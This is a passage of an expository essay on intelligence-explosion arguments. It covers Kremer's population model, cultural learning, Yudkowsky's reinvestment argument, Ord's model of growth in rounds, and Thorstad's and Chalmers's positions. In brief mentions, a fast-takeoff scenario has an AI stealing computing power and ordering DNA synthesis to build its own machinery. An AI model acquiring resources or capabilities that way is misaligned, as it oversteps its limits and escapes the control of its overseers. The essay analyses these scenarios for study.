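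5. From step 3, population grows at 1/(1−α) times the rate of technology, or three times as fast. Putting in step 4, its growth rate is 3 × g × p.

The growth rate is thus proportional to the number of people already alive, even though nobody in the model becomes more intelligent. In ordinary models of animals with a limited food supply, the growth rate falls as numbers rise. Kremer's main estimate puts the human rate at about 0.52% a year for every billion people, so a population of one billion doubles in about 95 years, then again in 48 and again in 24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 191 years. Solomonoff's self-improving computers followed the same pattern. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, as Ord notes, so it is singular as well as super-exponential, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time.

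Kremer's estimates of world population, from which the doubling times below follow, show the acceleration and the end of it.

| Period | People at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0007% | 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
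| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

The doubling time of the world's population fell from nearly two thousand years in 10,000 BC to 34 years in the 1960s, though human brains did not get larger. Accelerating growth is therefore not enough to identify an intelligence explosion.

Strict proportionality fits much less well. Using Kremer's 0.52% and starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the equation gives about 5 million in AD 1 instead of 170 million. Starting from 170 million in AD 1, it gives an infinite population soon after 1100. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land, and perhaps biological evolution, sped up early growth, and he points to catastrophes such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests as slowing it later. Hanson describes the same history as a series of exponential stretches, each faster than the last.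 The evidence supports a general tendency for larger populations to grow faster, but it doesn't determine the exact curve.

The figures are partly guesswork. Kremer took most of them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) shows how much other series depend on it. The economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for everything before 1500, and Bradford De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's own population figures, so their agreement with Kremer only weakly confirms his figures. Kremer also considers whether errors created the pattern. He argues that random errors would tend to hide it, because an underestimate of population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast for so few people.

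#### Could knowledge have accelerated without more people?

A large stock of knowledge might make new discoveries easier, so that technological growth accelerates even without more people. For this to explain the historical acceleration, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. Kremer concludes that the acceleration needed more people.

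The prediction that larger populations grow faster holds even if ideas become harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, later inventions bring smaller percentage gains. The population growth rate is then proportional to about the 2/3 power of population, so a population twice as large still grows about 1.6 times as fast.

#### What happened to the cut-off regions

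The end of the last ice age provided something close to an experiment on whether more people produce more ideas. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people do produce more ideas, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster.

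In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, had 0.36. Mainland Australia had 0.026 and no agriculture. Tasmania lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference to technology, the four regions still inhabited in 1500 would rank in this order by chance only once in 24 times.

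Four regions are a small sample, though, and large regions have advantages besides more inventors. A large continent is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would also favour the Old World. Kremer's equation also needs a growth rate per billion people about six times his main estimate to match the Old World's density, and even then it gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre. Tasmania is the most useful case for the question of brains, since its people lost techniques that their ancestors had mastered, and the loss can be explained without supposing that they had become less intelligent. A small population has few people who can make a given tool well, and when they die without a good pupil, some of the skill is lost.

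### Why the acceleration stopped

In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this type to world population and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. About eight billion people are now alive, and the population grows by less than 1% a year. Kremer's figure of 0.52% per billion people would give more than 4%.

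Kremer's explanation is that population takes decades to adjust to better technology, although the third step of his model treats the adjustment as immediate. While technology improved slowly, population growth could keep up and income per person stayed low. But technology improved faster as population grew, while the maximum rate of population growth did not rise. Eventually population could no longer keep up, and income per person began to rise.

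Up to a point, higher income lets more children survive. Beyond that point, people have fewer children. Economists still debate why. Possible reasons are that time spent on childcare costs more in lost earnings when wages are high, particularly women's wages, and that parents spend more on each child's education. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.8% in the 1980s, though there were far more people by then. This slowdown came from prosperity, unlike earlier interruptions caused by war and plague.

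So new technology kept making people richer, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow ever faster. Technology continued to improve. Growth in income per person had risen from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and Kremer puts it at no more than 3.5% in the twentieth, so the acceleration gave way to something closer to steady exponential growth.

People tend to have fewer children as they grow richer, which slows the growth in the number of human inventors. But if AI systems can do the work of inventors, the number of inventors depends on how many computers people build and how efficiently the systems use them, and neither is limited by birth rates.

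### Better brains or better learning?

Christiano doubted that people owe their success mainly to superior individual intelligence. Henrich, who gives the fullest case for that doubt, argues that without the cultural know-how they inherit, individual humans are not particularly more intelligent in general than other apes. Know-how made larger brains worth having, because there was more to learn, and larger brains then added to the know-how.

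Such a loop is hard to start. The benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks only if there is plenty to learn, and there is little to learn until brains are good enough to accumulate knowledge. Henrich proposes that the loop started when our ancestors came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands for tools, let them find tools that others had left behind, and pushed them into larger groups for safety from predators. He admits this part is speculative.

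But learning from others itself depends on the brain. Tomasello attributes cumulative culture to one mental difference: people's ability, or at least willingness, to understand and share intentions. In *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, de Saint-Laurent (2015) objects that Tomasello underrates the social skills of other apes. Another group of psychologists emphasizes technical reasoning, the ability to work out how a tool acts on the world. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a brain-imaging study from this group, identifies two drivers of technological culture, accurate transmission and innovation, and criticizes decades of research for focusing mostly on transmission.

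Much of the disagreement over brains and culture goes away when the gap between chimpanzees and humans is separated from the gap between early and modern humans. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, yet no group of them, however large, has accumulated anything like farming, so some difference in brains must separate them from people. A forager of 10,000 BC and a modern engineer have much the same brain, so the difference between them is culture. Researchers still dispute whether the change that separated humans from other apes was a general gain in intelligence or a narrower gain in the ability to learn from others.

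If general intelligence gave humans control over other species, then a modest advantage in brains was enough. A machine somewhat more intelligent than any person might gain a similar advantage, even alone, and Good would be right to compare such a machine with a single "man however clever."

If social learning set humans apart, the great jump came when people began to accumulate knowledge, a start that can happen only once. A machine slightly more capable than a person would join an economy in which people have been accumulating knowledge for thousands of years. As one more contributor, it would not add knowledge faster than the rest of civilization. The number of such machines and how well they learn from one another would matter more than how far the best of them surpasses the best human.

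Human culture accumulates slowly partly because people copy imperfectly, spend their first two decades learning, can master only a small part of what is known, and die. Machines do not share these limits to the same degree. An exact copy of a program keeps everything the original learned, so its copying accuracy is well past the threshold in the simulations of social learning. Large language models also start from the accumulated output of human culture. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) stress this point in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They count language and writing among earlier intelligence explosions and expect the next one to come from many interacting people and AI systems, not from one superior mind. One machine of human ability would barely change Kremer's sum, which counts inventors, but a hundred million copies would change it substantially if there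 were enough computers to run them and the copies did not all have the same ideas.

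## What changes when intelligence is used to build more intelligence

An engineer who invents a better tool still has the same brain. The tool may speed up the next invention, as writing and better farming did, but the engineer's neurons fire no faster, and the engineer's children have to learn from scratch. In Good's process, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which then does the next round of design. Each round therefore improves the designer's own intelligence, rather than only the tools, food and company around it.

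People have compounded their gains from farming, science and computers for thousands of years. But as Yudkowsky points out, they have never been able to use those gains to build themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better wiring. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its growth curve to lie sharply above the human one.

### Cognitive reinvestment

In what Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment, a mind uses the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then uses those to do more or better thinking. Whether an explosion follows depends on the return, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

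He explains the return by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to after one round of splitting. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k stays above 1, it grows exponentially. He then sorts opinions about AI by the k they imply.

People who expect a "fizzle" think k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so the gain grows only as the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gains log(1,000,000), or 13.81551 units. If it adds those units to the million and tries again, it gains 13.81552, so its self-improvement has effectively stopped.

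People who expect k to be slightly above 1 point to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades with billions of intelligent people reinvesting what they earn. They argue that one AI would be tiny compared with that economy, so growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson still expected much faster growth than today's, estimating that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year.

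Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short, because the AI can rewrite its own software, or rent or steal far more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The length of a round matters as much as k. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from fragments of atoms that had already split, and without them k would have been below 1. Had k been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that came out at once, the return per round would have been the same, but the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

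#### Folding a curve in on itself

Yudkowsky guesses at the return on reinvestment with a method he calls "folding in". It starts from the rate at which people have improved something while their own abilities stayed fixed, then assumes that each improvement also speeds up the improvers. The simplest case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers who run on the computers will need 9 months for the next doubling and 4.5 for the one after. Counting the first 18 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Solomonoff's 1985 example has the same form but starts from a doubling time of two years.

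Yudkowsky uses the 36 months only to argue that, on any sensible account of how people make better chips, faster people would make them sooner. He doesn't offer the figure as a forecast. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed Moore's law continuing at its old pace after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. But a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would live through the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, and it is hard to see why it would still need a year and a half to design the next chip.

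Hanson distrusts this style of argument because anyone can invent hidden quantities such as "difficulty" or "returns", and nobody can check them against a future that hasn't happened. He prefers to extend measured trends. Yudkowsky replies that people who compare AI with the past all choose different parts of it, as Kurzweil did with Moore's law and Hanson with the arrival of farming and industry. Both complaints are fair. Folding intelligence back into its own improvement indicates the direction of change, but we can predict a date only if we already know how the difficulty changes.

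### What software can do that a brain cannot

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 survey of the arguments by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists advantages that an AI would have because it is software. People can copy a program, edit it, run it faster and give it more hardware, none of which they can do with a brain.

A copy of a trained program can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on, without the years of childhood a person needs.

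An intelligence can improve itself by editing its own workings. Yudkowsky describes the brain as "undocumented spaghetti code" running on tiny, noisy filaments that surgeons can hardly read, let alone rewrite. Today's neural networks are easier to edit, though this is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Anyone who has a network's file can change any number in it, but nobody knows in general which changes would make the system more intelligent, so developers mostly train it again and test the result.

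Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes that physics allows thought at least a million times as fast as ours. A program can also run on as many processors as its owner can pay for, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human head.

These advantages probably differ in value. Yudkowsky ranks having more minds lowest, having larger or faster minds higher, and having better-designed minds highest. He argues that adding minds helps least because many discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Intel, the chip maker, could afford to double its research staff but doesn't, presumably because that would not deliver new chips in half the time. Garry Kasparov won a chess match against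 a team called the World, whose many members voted on each move. If Yudkowsky is right, a hundred million copies of one program would add less to research than a hundred million inventors do in Kremer's model. But copies could share what they learn far more completely than people can, so the comparison with groups of people may underestimate them.

The same reasoning makes Yudkowsky doubt that Moore's law would matter much in an intelligence explosion. New chips take years, and an AI would prefer improvements that it could reinvest sooner. If an AI could multiply its ability by 1.001 every hour, it would gain more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than it would from a single improvement that took a year and multiplied its ability by 100. But that gain depends on being able to repeat the small improvement every hour, and small software tricks are the kind of improvement that runs out.

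### Ord's model of growth in rounds

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat growth as continuous, so that every gain feeds back immediately. They make the rate of growth proportional to some power r of current capability. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's equation.

Ord objects that feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes the growth well enough. AI development also goes in steps, but each can take months or years, because somebody has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next.

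His model therefore tracks capability after each round and the length of the round, called the generation time. On a graph of capability over time, each round is a step whose width is the generation time. Capability at any date is the height of the last completed step.

From this he derives a theorem. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
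2. Capability grows past every bound as the rounds continue.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains make a finite total. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't lift it above that ceiling. If the lengths have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and carry capability past every level before then. Ord names the finite-sum condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.

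Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so that their lengths shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. Suppose also that each round multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 2, capability goes to 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, but growth is still not singular. If the nth round instead lasts 1 divided by n to the power 1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability, growth is singular, because the total time is finite and capability still grows without limit.

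In the continuous models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model with rounds, this can happen only if each round's gains get larger and the rounds also get shorter. Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time as the normal case for AI systems that improve their successors.

### The same gain at three different speeds

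The speed of growth depends heavily on the generation time. For example, suppose each round of improvement multiplies capability by 1.5 and the first round takes 12 months.

If every round takes 12 months, capability rises about 7.6 times in five years. This is plain exponential growth, with a doubling about every 20 months.

Next, suppose each round takes two thirds as long as the one before, because a designer that is 1.5 times as capable does the same work in two thirds of the time. The rounds last 12 months, 8, 5.3, 3.6 and so on, and any number of them together takes less than 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months. The twentieth round ends about eight hours before the 36 months are up, with capability at 3,325 times its starting level, and the next round takes less than three hours.

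Finally, suppose three months of every round cannot be shortened, perhaps because a training run or the delivery of equipment takes that long, while the other nine months shrink by a third each time. The rounds last 12, 9, 7, 5.7, 4.8 months and so on. Eleven of them fit into five years, and capability rises about 86-fold.

| Time since the start | Rounds always 12 months | Rounds shrink by a third | Three months cannot shrink |
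|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2½ years | 2.25 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 3.4 | no limit | 5.1 |
| 4 years | 5.1 | | 17 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | | 86 |

After two years the three columns are identical, so someone who had recorded only capability could not tell which process was under way. Ord shows more generally that observing growth over a limited period is not enough to tell whether it is singular.

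Human culture resembles the first column. Each new person needs about twenty years to grow up and learn, no matter what the previous generation discovered. Some rounds of cultural improvement are much shorter, such as the twenty-minute rounds in the wheel experiment, but a faster wheel did not make the next student think faster. Biological evolution, with its 25-year generations, also belongs in this column.

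In Kremer's history of population, growth accelerated for thousands of years, but the rounds did not get shorter. Each round added more because more people were alive to have ideas. By Ord's theorem, such a process can accelerate for a very long time but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Kremer's equation has a date at which population becomes infinite only because it treats growth as continuous rather than as a series of rounds. Its doubling times shrink from 95 years to six and below, which is impossible for humans, who take about fifteen years to become parents.

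Growth can be overwhelming without becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive rounds of improvement take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, their total length has no finite limit. If each round still multiplies capability by 1.5, the first five years contain 82 rounds, and capability rises by a factor of about 270 trillion.

### From human pace to saturation

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. Finding a better way to pretrain a model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. The shortest loops cover only a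 small part of the work. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will make some progress and then stall, because the underlying model hasn't changed.

Even Yudkowsky's fast scenario includes waits of this kind. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which he says have a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the resulting proteins to build better machinery. Although 72 hours is very short for industry, it is a very long wait for a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person.

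A minimum length for the rounds leads to a particular history, which Ord divides into phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate keeps rising, so the curve is super-exponential. Somewhere in this climb lies what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system itself drives most of its own improvement.
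3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
4. Capability approaches a limit, and the curve bends over into an S.

The third column of the table shows capability over the first three phases. At first it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. As the rounds shorten towards three months, growth approaches a factor of 1.5 a quarter, or about five a year. This shift is nearly complete by the eleventh round, which lasts 3.2 months. The super-exponential phase, which looks most like an explosion, may therefore be a fairly brief transition between two periods of ordinary exponential growth. In Ord's version, each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each round added only a constant amount, growth in the phase at machine pace would be linear.

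Several limits could end an intelligence explosion, and they would do so at very different levels of capability. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of other ways of using the same chips. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. The first system may also have a flaw that its successors inherit and cannot fix. Writers who assume that an intelligence explosion must end near omniscience have considered only the limits on a perfect reasoner, and Ord warns against that assumption.

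He also warns against taking comfort from his theorem. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### The objection that ideas get harder to find

The argument so far assumes that each round brings the same gain for the same amount of work. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges that assumption. The hypothesis, as he uses the term, is roughly that Good's explosion will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

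He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put ever more people and money into it, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold.

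Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not relieve the shortage of easy ideas, because the shortage comes from the problem, not from whoever is working on it. His one concession is that machines would cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master.

In the example with shrinking rounds, each designer is 1.5 times as capable as the last. If each new improvement also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the rounds shrink by a fifth instead of a third, and infinitely many fit into 60 months instead of 36. If each takes 1.5 times as much work, every round lasts 12 months. If each takes twice as much work, the rounds get longer, and after five years capability has risen only 3.4 times. So harder ideas don't always prevent an explosion, but they do if difficulty rises at least as fast as the designers' capability.

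#### Jones's equation and the software reply

The economist Charles Jones put the same contest into an equation in 1995. He was writing about ordinary economic growth, and Ord explains how others have since applied his equation to AI:

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β is above zero and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, so even exponential growth is impossible. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the number of people has too.

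Recent work on AI, including a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, responds by redefining L. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently their software uses computers. The number of AI researchers is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers on the same machines, with no new factories. When C × A replaces L in the equation, the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1, and growth accelerates even though each idea is harder to find than the last. In the continuous version of the equation, A reaches infinity in a finite time.

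The reply already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the dispute is about the sizes of λ and β. Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that the effect can be mild. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up that pace took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, which is only about four doublings. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and twice the transistors had meant twice the researchers, their number would have doubled 21 times when four were enough. This calculation is rough because the real effort included laboratories and factories that thinking alone cannot replace. And with transistors about ten atoms wide, the past 21 doublings are weak evidence about the next 21.

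Efficiency in training is nearer to what Davidson and his colleagues model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. By the same reasoning as for chips, λ is larger than β if research effort has been growing by less than threefold a year. The number of researchers probably has grown more slowly than that. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the same work estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year. If experiments have grown at a similar rate and matter as much as people do, effort has grown faster than efficiency and λ is smaller than β. A software explosion would take place on a nearly fixed stock of computers, so whether it happens may depend on how far clever researchers can make do with less computation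 for experiments.

The calculation makes an explosion look more likely if the number of computers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort worldwide is growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If machines can replace researchers, research labour L would start to grow at roughly the machines' rate once their labour was comparable with that of humans.

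The software reply still differs from Good's argument. In these models, efficiency explodes, and Ord remarks that "labour explosion" would be a better name. The result is an enormous number of researchers as good as people, which Yudkowsky ranks as the least valuable use of extra computing power. Ord treats the models as a lower bound because the same systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, which nobody has yet modelled.

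#### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's second worry is that the slowest part of the process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine tenths of a job becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Likewise, in the example where three months of each round cannot be shortened, no round is ever more than four times as fast as the first. For hardware, the slow parts include mining materials, building plants and generating electricity.

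Bottlenecks and harder ideas limit growth in different ways. A bottleneck sets a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth but still allows a fast exponential. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, that exponential will eventually slow too.

His third piece of evidence is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding has improved only linearly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear rise in a score can reflect exponential growth in the underlying ability. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and as Ord notes, the Elo scale is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in those odds.

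Thorstad and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different stages of growth. Thorstad accepts that declining productivity may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but he denies that growth could continue through many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the first few rounds. He says it would be an odd coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research. That may well happen later, but until then there would be large gains. Seven or eight rounds like those in the table would raise capability about twentyfold. Whether that leaves human intelligence "far behind" depends on where human intelligence lies on the scale.

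## Why the line is drawn at human level

Many writers reserve the terms "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" for what happens once machines pass human level. They exclude evolution and culture, however much intelligence and knowledge these added. Some draw the line at human level because they think nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do. Others point out that at this level a machine becomes a better designer than the people who designed it. A third group draws the line where a system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, which could happen well before or well after it matches general human ability.

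### Vinge's singularity

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He would be surprised, he wrote, if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

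The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, for a point that ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only more technical riches than people could absorb. He also described a scenario in which the singularity never happens because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s, and no computer ever "wakes up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Hardware kept improving, so that scenario didn't occur.

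Vinge drew the line at human level by comparing people with animals. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the world. People can imagine the results of an action, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that machines that ran such mental tests even faster would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals.

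The comparison leaves out culture. Modern humans have always been able to ask "what if", yet their technology hardly changed for nearly all of that time. Quick mental tests apparently bring quick progress only when there is a large stock of knowledge to apply them to. Machines would inherit that knowledge, so they would not have to repeat the long wait. The comparison also makes the coming change the second of its kind, after the rise of humans, which makes it awkward to reserve a word for it.

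Vinge listed four possible routes to a superhuman mind: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network of computers and their users that "wakes up", interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought improving people through networks and interfaces was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because in humans the hardest problems have already been solved.

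### How the vocabulary separated

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

- **Accelerating change** (Ray Kurzweil). The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the future. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so that forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely.
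- **Event horizon** (Vinge). The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being equally smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest people closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the machines reach physical limits far above us.

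Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099 makes predictions that the strong event horizon rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its present pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion.

Human level plays a different part in each school. In the accelerating change school, it is one more point on the curve. In the event horizon school, it matters because people are trying to predict what smarter minds will do. In the intelligence explosion school, it matters because people design the machines. The strong event horizon claim, that the future is completely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist, goes too far. A weak chess player can't predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but can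 safely predict that it will win.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word in a moderate sense, for the repeated process Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Other writers avoid the word "singularity" or limit its use. Muehlhauser and Salamon put "intelligence explosion" in the title of their 2012 survey, although it appeared in a volume on the singularity hypothesis. The narrower term doesn't commit them to a smooth curve of progress or an unpredictable future, and their argument doesn't depend on either, because it rests on what software can do and a brain cannot. Ord uses "singularity" only in its mathematical sense, and remarks that futurists have often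 given the word an almost mystical undertone.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers built the human line into his definitions. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
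2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Each step holds only if there is no "defeater". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, then improving it will yield AI+. Improving some other methods wouldn't produce more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent.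 Simulating a brain has the same problem, because once the simulation is accurate, more accuracy won't make it more intelligent.

The third premise spells out the repetition in Good's argument. AI₁ is the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀. AI₁ designs AI₂, which designs AI₃, and enough steps of at least a certain size lead to AI++.

This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent system is always better, in the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, gains would not shrink in a way that stopped Good's machines after a small total improvement. Chalmers finds it plausible because small differences between people can make large differences to what they design. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. But Turing was working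 on a problem that few people had yet tackled, so the example is weak evidence about fields where the easy ideas have already been found.

The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

Human level matters because people are the designers the process starts from, but the third premise does not require AI₀ to be human. Chalmers says the path could in principle begin with a system far below human level, if it could design something better than itself. As a theoretical example, he cites computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself, but he thinks people are the clearest case.

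In a footnote, he considers whether evolution would count too, since less intelligent animals have given rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. He excludes it by taking "creation" to mean something more direct. The proportionality thesis gives this definition some substance, because a machine that is better at design is better at designing its successor, while greater intelligence does not make an ape better at producing intelligent offspring.

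Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach the level of AI++ even without machines. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that this ignores how long the growth would take. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. Culture has perhaps raised the abilities of whole communities by as much as the gap between mouse and human, but that took 100,000 years, and Hanson gave no argument that it would now take only centuries. The reply works, but it distinguishes the explosion from earlier growth only by its speed. The proportionality thesis gives a deeper distinction because it concerns how the growth happens.

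### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

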